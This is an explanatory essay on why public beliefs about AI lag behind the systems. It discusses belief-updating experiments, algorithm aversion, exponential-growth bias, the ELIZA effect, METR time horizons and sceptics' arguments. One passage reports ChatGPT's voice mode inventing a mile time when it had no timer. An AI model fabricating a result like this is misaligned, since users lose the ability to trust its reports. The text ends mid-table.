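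To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who insists on 99% confidence because mistakes would have serious consequences, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

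The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In the high-stakes case, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong. That confidence works out at roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, and with only 500 pairs of questions the difference could be chance. The researchers also divided each model's score by the highest it could have achieved, so GPT-4's result doesn't reflect that it makes fewer mistakes. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at anticipating the mistakes of the more capable model. That is still a problem for uses such as medical advice, because seeing the model's good answers does little to help people predict its bad ones.

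### When people see a machine make a mistake

Before language models were in common use, psychologists had found that people react strongly to machine errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. One task was to predict how well students would do on a business course. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

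Later studies qualified this finding. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail. *Watch Me Improve* (2021), by Benedikt Berger and colleagues, found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but less on the algorithm once they had seen both make errors. That difference disappeared if the algorithm visibly improved with experience. Dietvorst and his co-authors also reported in 2018 that people were much readier to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

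Algorithm aversion therefore seems to be more a reaction to seeing machines fail than a general dislike of them. High expectations may explain part of this reaction. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, 43% of predictions about ChatGPT gave it a 100% chance of success, compared with 14% of those about people. Someone who thinks a machine can't be wrong ought to change their mind when it is, but that doesn't justify betting on the human forecaster after watching the model do better.

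### Slow learning and unrelated tasks

People do not always overreact to an AI's errors. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults changed their beliefs about an AI little as it succeeded and failed. Each person worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel-planning problems and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. A simulated AI, with answers scripted in advance, was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. On each of the 7,200 trials, a participant chose whether to rely on the AI, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

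To set a standard for how much each estimate should move, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. The less their estimate would change, the more firmly they held it. For example, someone who starts at 60%, as if they had seen the AI get six of ten earlier answers right, should move to 7/11 (64%) after a success and 6/11 (55%) after a failure.

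Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have (47% to 52%, depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent answers to the opening questions).

This closely resembles conservatism as the psychologist Ward Edwards described it in 1968. In his best-known example, one bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people say there is a 70–80% chance that the bag is the mostly red one. The correct answer is 97%, because each extra red multiplies the odds by 7/3 and there are four more reds than blues. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. The participants in the AI experiment were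 at the low end of that range.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and reports that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after the AI's answer. Among those that did, the average response was 95% of the standard. The overall average of one half therefore came mostly from combining estimates that did not change with estimates that changed by roughly the right amount.

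That doesn't mean people learned almost perfectly whenever they paid attention, because the researchers selected only the estimates that changed and so left out every case in which someone should have changed an estimate but didn't. People may also have revised a belief without changing their estimate. Someone who thinks in steps of five or ten points may reasonably leave the slider alone when the evidence justifies a change of three. But some of the unchanged estimates seem to reflect a failure to learn. Participants who never changed an estimate were off by about 30 points on average at both the start and the end of a task, while the others' average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

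Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs carried over between tasks. If someone finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than someone else's, they typically started the next about three points higher, even though tasks such as grammar and trip planning have little in common. The researchers treated any carry-over as irrational, which is too strict because participants knew they were using the same AI and could reasonably guess that one good at some tasks would be good at others. Some of the link may also reflect general trust in machines, since people with more of it gave higher estimates at the start of every task. Still, the AI was three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar, so carrying over even a modest part of an earlier impression could mislead people.

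Other research suggests that people tend to form a single impression of an AI. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which participants saw AI agents as one unified intelligence despite evidence against it. In their own interviews with 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot, people often blamed their own wording when it gave a poor answer. Users who do this learn little about the system from the failure, whether or not the wording was to blame.

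### Does it help to know the error rates?

One remedy is to tell people how accurate an AI is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* with 377 Americans, who each judged 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates.

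About half the participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others learned that it was right about 76% of the time. With each recommendation, the researchers reminded them that the AI correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21.

The information barely affected how much people changed their estimates or their opinion of the AI. When the researchers asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the informed group answered 68% on average and the other group 67%, although the informed group's answers were generally somewhat closer to the truth.

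People in both groups changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion. Participants who were almost certain that someone was under 21 first put the chance that the person was 21 or older at 2.5% on average, then raised it to 32% when the AI disagreed. If they had trusted their first estimate, the published error rates would have justified raising it to only about 7%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by just eight points after the same recommendation, although the error rates would have justified about 24 points.

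These calculations assume that the AI and the participant make independent mistakes, which may be wrong because both are looking at the same photograph. A big change from near certainty can also be wise for someone who is often overconfident, and participants' first judgements were right only 62% of the time. The small changes by people who were unsure are harder to defend. Participants were right 66% of the time after seeing the AI's recommendations, but would have been right 76% of the time by always following them.

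Specialists can also give AI advice too little weight. Kovach and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists reading X-rays relied too much on their own first opinions. An AI system's low error rate doesn't help much if people don't know how to combine its advice with what they already think.

### Learning about a system that keeps changing

Participants in these experiments learned about one system that stayed the same, and in Biswas and colleagues' study they saw the correct answer immediately. Outside the laboratory, people use AI for many tasks, often never find out whether an answer was right, and may be using a new version without noticing. None of these experiments followed people's beliefs through several model releases, so none directly measured how people learn about AI progress.

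The standard that Biswas and colleagues used assumes that the AI's accuracy is fixed, so an old answer counts as much as the latest one. By that standard, someone who has seen 100 answers from a system should change their estimate of its accuracy by less than one percentage point after the next answer. But if a new model has replaced the old one, most of those 100 answers may be nearly irrelevant, and the first few from the new model should count for much more. If people revise their estimates too little even by the fixed-accuracy standard, those estimates will lag further behind when the system is improving.

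People who revise their views slowly can eventually catch up with an AI system whose ability stays fixed or jumps only once, but they may never catch up with one that improves steadily. Suppose a model's success rate on some task rises by 10 percentage points a year, and once a year an observer closes half the gap between their estimate and the actual rate. Eventually, the estimate will be 10 points too low just after each revision, or 30 points too low if the observer closes only a quarter of the gap each time.

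People may also carry their impressions from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. An old chatbot's mistakes could lower someone's opinion of a new one in the same way. Berger's finding about visible improvement suggests that it might help to show people the old and new models attempting the same task. But his participants saw an adviser learn during the experiment, rather than hearing that a company had released a new version.

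Human projection, or judging AI by what people find difficult, could lead observers to change their minds too late and then too much. In an extension of Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a business judges AI this way while the AI improves over time. At first, the business rejects the AI even for tasks the AI already does better than people. Once the AI's overall record looks good enough, the business uses it for everything, including tasks people still do better. The researchers derived this result mathematically and did not observe it in real companies.

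*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes another mathematical model, in which workers who underrate an AI put more effort than necessary into each project and so gain less from each improvement in the AI. Workers who overrate it check and correct its work too little, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI can then reduce the total amount of successful work.

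The habits of inference in these experiments may persist after the systems that participants judged are replaced, because experiments have found conservatism since the 1960s, in judgements about poker chips as well as AI. But Vafa and colleagues expect that the way people generalise from a model's answers may change as they get to know language models, and recommend repeating the measurements.

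## Why does the common picture of AI lag behind the systems?

Unlike the participants in those experiments, who saw the answers of the system they were judging, most of the public has seen little of what the strongest AI systems do. Surveys have measured this lack of exposure well. Commentators also attribute the lag to a poor feel for exponential growth, the expectation that progress is about to stop, memories of past hype, and dislike of AI. Psychologists have measured some of these factors on other topics, but there is little direct evidence of how much they affect beliefs about AI. Other influences make AI look more capable than it is.

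Evidence for the lag is patchy, because polls usually ask how people feel about AI rather than what they think it can do. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February what kind of AI came to mind first. Chatbots came to mind for 29%, robots or science fiction for 8%, and agents for fewer than 0.5%, although agents do much of the work that impresses specialists. A first association isn't a considered opinion, but members of the public also predicted a later date than experts did for AI to beat the best human forecasters. The public still sees AI as advancing. In Pew's survey, 63% said it was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

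### What people have used

The share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI grew from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About half of adults now use chatbots. ChatGPT is the most common, used by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini and 6% for Claude.

Most of this use is light. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI in March and asked further questions of the half who had used an AI service in the past week.

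| Answer | Share | Asked of |
|---|---|---|
| Used no AI service in the past week | 49% | All adults |
| Pays for a ChatGPT subscription | 4% | All adults |
| Has a ChatGPT subscription through an employer or school | 3% | All adults |
| Did only one or two quick tasks on the busiest day | 62% | Past week's users |
| Has ever used AI for technical work, such as maths or programming | 37% | Past week's users |
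| Has ever used a system that completes tasks on its own | 9% | Past week's users |
| Isn't sure how often the service switches to a weaker or slower version | 25% | Past week's users |

Only about one adult in 20 had both used AI that week and ever tried an agent. Someone who doesn't know that a service has switched to a weaker model may also blame that model's mistakes on AI in general.

Bank records also show that few people pay for AI. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *Not quite mAInstream*, found that about 3% of Bank of America's customer households were paying for it, and CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites a PNC figure of about 2% of American households. Both figures leave out subscriptions that employers pay for.

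For much of 2025, most free users also missed the main technical advance, reasoning models. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that under 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers had been using a reasoning model each day (Willison, 2025). The shares rose to 7% and 24% after the release of GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically. These are OpenAI's own figures, and some people may have used a reasoning model on other days. Still, most free users were probably judging AI by a type of model that specialists already considered out of date.

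Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) used these figures to explain the muted public response to GPT-5. That explanation is doubtful because people who had never used a reasoning model should have noticed a bigger improvement than those who had, and because many users were angry that OpenAI had removed older models they liked.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *The Three AI Pills* that most people have used only ChatGPT, for trivial tasks, and "hold years old memories of its failings". The surveys support the claim about trivial tasks. The claim about old memories is harder to check, because Pew asked non-users why they don't use chatbots but not when they last tried one. Old memories can't explain everyone's views, though. In August 2024, 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot, and by February 2026, 49% were using them, so at least about a third of the 2026 users must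 have started after August 2024.

The surveys therefore show that few people have used the strongest systems, but not how much this explains what people believe. People on paid plans also use AI differently. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employers paid. But people who already thought highly of AI may have been more willing to pay for it. A better test would be to give current agents to a random half of a group for a few weeks, then ask everyone what AI can do.

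### Underestimating exponential growth

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth, in which each number is a fixed multiple of the last. In the best-known experiments, published by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in 1975, participants saw a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

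Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same bias in household finance in 2009. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 for furniture and repays $1,200 in 12 equal monthly instalments. Many people say the interest rate is 20%, but it is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. In their American survey data, nearly everyone underestimated such rates, and the households with the largest errors tended to borrow more and save less.

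Suppose an AI system's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. An observer who sees it rise by seven hours in the first year might expect it to rise by seven hours every year.

| Time | Actual horizon | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| After one year | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| After two years | 64 hours | 15 hours |
| After three years | 512 hours | 22 hours |

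After three years, the observer expects a system that can do about half a week's work, but the actual system can do about three months of full-time work.

Neither study asked about AI, so it is a reasonable guess that this bias affects beliefs about AI. Other errors can also be mistaken for it. Many people in AI Digest's survey understood that growth compounds but underestimated AI companies' revenue because they assumed too low a growth rate.

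A rising time horizon can also mislead people who do understand exponential growth, because equal steps on METR's chart don't always stand for equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

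### Expecting growth to level off

Some people understand the trend but expect it to end soon. Growth often follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which looks exponential at first, is steepest at an inflection point and then flattens out. An epidemic, for example, slows once most people have caught the disease.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, about eight months earlier. A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. The best horizons at that time were a little under two hours on the task set the paper used, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly three or four hours.

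The sigmoid fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential curve, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. The comparison is biased towards the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. Their second model multiplies a system's basic ability by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. That model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, a year later than the simple curve did for overall ability.

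The next results were far above the simple curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR's switch to a larger task set explains little of the gap. The switch raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same increase would raise a four-hour ceiling only to about six hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was uncertain enough to leave some doubt that the curve was too low, but the result for Mythos Preview left very little.

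*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who saw sigmoids too early. The runners-up are official forecasters who repeatedly expected solar power to stop accelerating, and United Nations projections that kept showing falling birth rates about to level off. The post is right about the curve but unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that they weren't making a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They were right on their main point, that the data then available couldn't rule out either curve, because an exponential curve and the early part of a sigmoid look almost the same.

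Growth does end, as the post accepts. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer who knew the limits of each engine could have seen that coming, but nobody understands AI progress that well. For such cases the post recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for *T* years, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is then

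*t* / (*T* + *t*)

For a trend that started seven years ago, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

This estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If we count only the faster progress since early 2024, the trend is about three years old and, under this rule, has a 40% chance of ending within two years. The rule also assumes that nothing else is known, but people know something about the cost of chips and the supply of training data. It is best used as a check on anyone who is sure whether the trend will end this year.

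Cotra expected the trend to continue through 2026, and guessed early that year that the horizon for software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure that. Reaching 100 hours from 12 hours in February would take about three doublings in ten months.

No one has measured how many people expect progress to stop soon, or whether this expectation explains their views of current systems. Todd's overcautious forecasts are a mild example of the expectation.

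### Past hype and company claims

People who remember failed AI booms have good reason to doubt a new one. Interest and funding collapsed in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s when expert systems disappointed their buyers. How much to doubt the next promise depends on why the earlier ones failed. Language models don't need the hand-written rules that held back expert systems, so that limitation is no reason to doubt them. One reason that still applies is the gap between a good demonstration and a dependable service, which held back driverless cars.

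Observers also have good reason to discount what companies say about their own products. Suppose a company announces a breakthrough 95% of the time when its new model really is one, and 80% of the time when it isn't. The announcement is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so an observer who thought a breakthrough 20% likely should raise that estimate to about 23%. Ignoring the announcement would be a very small mistake. It is a larger mistake to apply the same discount to evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as a computer-checked proof or a result on questions that outsiders wrote and kept private.

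It is plausible that past hype and sales talk hold back beliefs about AI, but the idea rests more on argument than on measurement. In Pew's February survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and only 8% had a lot. These figures don't measure whether people believe what companies claim about AI's abilities, because a company can be irresponsible and still describe its product accurately.

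### When dislike becomes disbelief

People who hate what AI is doing to artists or schools may find it satisfying to hear that AI doesn't work. On internet forums, some people treat any description of what AI can do as advertising for the companies that make it. Mowshowitz complains of people who call AI worthless because it directed them to a closed shop or suggested the wrong number of pizzas, but he gives no figures for how common they are.

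Dislike of AI is easy to find. In Pew's survey, 40% of Americans expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% a positive one. The half who didn't use chatbots gave these as major reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason |
|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% |
| Concern about how their personal information will be used | 54% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% |
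| Don't know how to use them | 29% |

The 45% who distrust the answers hold a belief about what chatbots can do, or at least how reliable they are, but the survey can't show where that belief came from. They might distrust the answers because they dislike chatbots, or an early chatbot's mistakes might have caused both the dislike and the distrust. Some of the distrust is justified, because chatbots still make things up.

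Research on other technologies offers some evidence that feelings affect beliefs. Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported in 2000 that people who read about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power tended to rate its risks as lower, although the text hadn't discussed risks. People seem to use a general feeling of approval or disapproval to fill in facts they don't know. Disapproval of AI could lower estimates of its abilities in the same way.

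There is also evidence that people who think AI is more capable don't always like it more. In 2025 Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they tended to rate it as less capable. And many people dislike AI because they think it works. Someone who fears losing a job to AI must believe it could do the job. A single measure of attitude would mix these people with those who think AI is useless, so researchers would need to ask about each reason separately.

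The same suspicion should apply to people who want AI to be powerful. Investors and employees with shares gain if others believe AI is powerful, and campaigners who warn about dangerous AI, such as Mowshowitz, are more persuasive if AI is advancing quickly. A motive is a reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong. The enthusiasts in AI Digest's survey, for example, forecast most of the 2025 benchmark scores quite well.

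### The ELIZA effect

People also overestimate machines, and did so long before language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched for certain words in what a person typed, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and returned the sentence as a question. Someone who typed "My boyfriend made me come here" would get back "Your boyfriend made you come here?" ELIZA had no information about boyfriends or anything else, but some users confided in it. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect.

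The original evidence is mostly anecdote, and some of it has other explanations. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thinks he was too quick to see a woman as stupid when she may simply have needed an outlet for her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions they knew ELIZA couldn't handle, to keep the illusion going. Those users weren't exactly fooled, but anyone who read their conversations without knowing they had avoided such questions would have seen few failures and overrated the program.

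With language models, the ELIZA effect is harder to separate from justified respect because, unlike ELIZA, they often do have the relevant knowledge. When people wrote nearly all fluent text, a clear and confident explanation was decent evidence that its writer knew the subject. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so its style is much weaker evidence. In experiments, people over-used an AI more often when it had a human-like name and logo, which is firmer evidence that appearances matter. The safest way to avoid the ELIZA effect is to judge a model on tasks where someone can check the result.

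### The best result and the usual one

Companies choose which results to show. Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly in one attempt out of ten. If its makers film 30 attempts, they have a 96% chance of getting at least one good video (1 − 0.9³⁰). A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten is almost certain to produce one in 30 attempts, but that makes it only 1.04 times as likely to do so as the worse robot. Viewers therefore learn almost nothing from the video about which robot they are watching. A single live attempt, announced in advance, would be nine times as likely to succeed with the better robot.

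Editing can make a demonstration even less informative. In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to follow a person's drawings and hand movements and reply aloud in real time. Google had prompted the model with still images and text, and shortened its replies.

Selection can also make AI look worse. In 2024, one of Google's AI summaries included advice to put glue on pizza, and the answer became famous. A system that gives a sensible answer 99.99% of the time will still give 1,000 bad ones in ten million, and people share the funniest. A system's best video or worst answer doesn't show how often it succeeds.

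Even careful measurements can leave people with an exaggerated idea of what is usual. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older task set, and a reader could easily take this to mean that it can do two-hour tasks. The curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. It can be written as

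chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which makes β about 0.8. For a task that takes a person one hour, less than half the headline figure, the formula gives a success rate of 66%, so GPT-5 would fail about one such task in three.

A single horizon figure can hide both failures and successes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at only 59 minutes. The model solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve used to estimate the horizon.

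## When is it reasonable to keep a sceptical view?

Some of the best-known sceptics study the latest models for a living, so lack of exposure can't explain their doubts. Their opponents often accuse them of moving the goalposts, or raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Sceptics sometimes do this, but a result can also be a good reason to raise the standard. Several current criticisms also rest on evidence that enthusiasts can't easily dismiss.

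### Chess and the goalposts

The historian Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in *Machines Who Think*. She called it an "odd paradox" that people stopped counting a problem as a test of intelligence once a program had solved it, so the field was always left with the problems it hadn't solved. Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss any piece of AI as mere computation as soon as they understand it. The computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested that people do this because they want to keep a special role for humans.

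Chess is the usual example of observers revising their views of what AI can do. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions per second. Critics then said that chess didn't require intelligence after all.

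The critics were right to change their standard. Chess had seemed a good test because every strong player anyone had met could also hold a conversation, learn a new job and plan a holiday. Deep Blue could do none of these things. A win at chess is evidence of general intelligence only if a program without it would probably lose, and Deep Blue showed that such a program could win.

Dropping a test has two consequences, though. Anyone who had predicted that only a generally intelligent machine would beat the world chess champion was wrong, and should be less sure of their judgement about which other tasks require intelligence. And a critic who said that chess proved nothing when Deep Blue won can't use a language model's illegal chess move as evidence against the model.

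A language model's successes are also much harder to explain away than Deep Blue's. Deep Blue only played chess, so one explanation was enough. When the same model translates, writes software and solves new mathematics problems, a critic needs either a separate explanation for each success or one that covers them all.

### Competence, performance and unfair tests

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people comparing humans with machines often confuse what a system knows (its competence) with what it does (its performance). Most of his examples concerned vision. Researchers had made abstract patterns that an image-recognition network confidently labelled as, say, a baseball, and many people concluded that such networks don't see at all as we do. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns like these and asked them to guess the machine's label, and they usually picked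 the right one. The network had to choose from a fixed list, so it couldn't answer "a pattern that looks a bit like a baseball". Firestone recommended putting similar limits on humans and machines before comparing them.

Good performance can mislead too. The Yale Review describes a network that identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

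Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against anthropocentric bias. One form of it is overlooking that something in a test made a model fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, the largest did at least as well as the people.

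The other form of bias is to assume that a method unlike ours can't show real competence. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned to add in clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. It converted the numbers into angles and combined rotations, which is a sound method even though people don't add that way.

Defenders of AI can abuse this argument by blaming every failure on the test. The remedy is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Sometimes an obstacle explains only part of a failure. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a man who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile and stopped it seconds later. It told him he had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Sam Altman said that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. The missing tool explains why the model couldn't time the run,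 but not why it made up a time.

### Failures no person would make

Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the essay in The Yale Review, doesn't deny that models do impressive things, but she objects that their failures are unlike a person's, so people can't use a model's successes to predict what else it can do. A person who does well on a bar exam probably has other skills a lawyer needs. But the exam's designers could assume that candidates hadn't memorised large parts of the internet, an assumption that is false for a language model. She wants AI researchers to use the kind of control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals.

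Newer examples support her. Early in 2026, people asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to get there too, but 42 of the 53 models tested recommended walking, R&D World reports. Yubo Li and colleagues then found that in six open-source models, the short distance had between 8.7 and 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal of washing the car. On a test of reading clock faces, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who coined the term "jagged intelligence", wrote in 2024 that models do some things very well and fail badly at others, and that "it's not always obvious which is which", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*.

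Mitchell's argument is a good reason not to infer from an exam result that a model can do a job, but it applies equally to failures. If skills don't go together in models as they do in people, a wrong answer about a car wash is weak evidence about whether the same model can find a bug in a program. The argument therefore supports testing a model on the work it will do, which it may pass. The car-wash question also doesn't reveal a limit of the method, since 11 of the 53 models got it right.

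Some people who expect a great deal from AI support her view. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. If he is right, developers can fix individual failures without making the next one easier to foresee.

### Reliability and borrowed tools

When METR reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was the horizon for 50% success. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a chart of tasks that a model fails half the time doesn't measure reliability.

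He is right that the difference is large. If Mythos Preview's success rate falls with task length in the same way as GPT-5's, a 16-hour horizon at 50% implies these horizons at higher success rates:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 2.8 hours |
| 95% | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations, because a few faulty tasks could distort a measurement at 99%. But if the curve keeps its shape, all four horizons double together. At one doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours within three years of when the 50% horizon did. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was about on trend at both 50% and 80% success. So reliability on METR's tasks is behind but improving. Rabanser and colleagues found much slower improvement in consistency, which is a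 reason to doubt that the same holds for other work.

Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress comes from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, rather than from larger models. Where the progress comes from doesn't matter to someone who wants a bug fixed, but it does matter for predictions, because progress that depends on automatic checking could slow down in fields where nothing can be checked automatically.

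But tools can't explain all of the models' success, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had none when it did about as well as the best conventional planner on Corrêa and colleagues' puzzles. People also wrote the rules for expert systems such as MYCIN, whereas a language model usually writes the program that its code interpreter runs, and the interpreter is useless if that program is wrong.

### From capability to use

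Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", accept that models are improving quickly. They doubt that this will change the world quickly, because people first have to turn a capable model into a dependable product and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs.

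They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to work. Mitchell quotes their argument that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles what professionals do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a similar criticism of METR's tasks, drawing on METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. A program scores every answer, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark barely helps us judge whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because agents have also improved at the real tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. But a METR horizon can't be read as the length of job a model could take over.

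The argument about slow adoption applies less to AI companies, whose staff can start using a new model immediately. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of agent time a day at list prices, and by October this had risen to $2,400. Staff don't pay for this time, and heavy use doesn't prove that the agents save time. Still, if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could rise quickly while most other businesses are still learning how to use the previous year's models.

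### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam makes the most specific sceptical case of late 2026 in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He compared the real tasks that agents complete inside two AI companies with what benchmarks would predict. He calculated the expected figure using the rule of thumb that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with about every five points a model gains on Epoch AI's capability index. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

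| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real tasks completed 80% of the time | about 9 minutes | about 16 minutes |
| Ratio of benchmark-based estimate to real length | 41 | 33 |
| Benchmark-based estimate | about 6 hours | about 9 hours |

Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for researchers' unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100, though he acknowledges that it anticipated some gap.

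Part of the gap comes from how METR measures time. METR says its two-hour tasks would take that long for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the code might need only a tenth of the time. Even after allowing for this difference, the benchmark-based figures would be three or four times too high, which is still a serious error.

The other side can also use OpenAI's figures. Between March and October, while agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46%, their rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's type of curve to them, we get rough horizons for real work at OpenAI:

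| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
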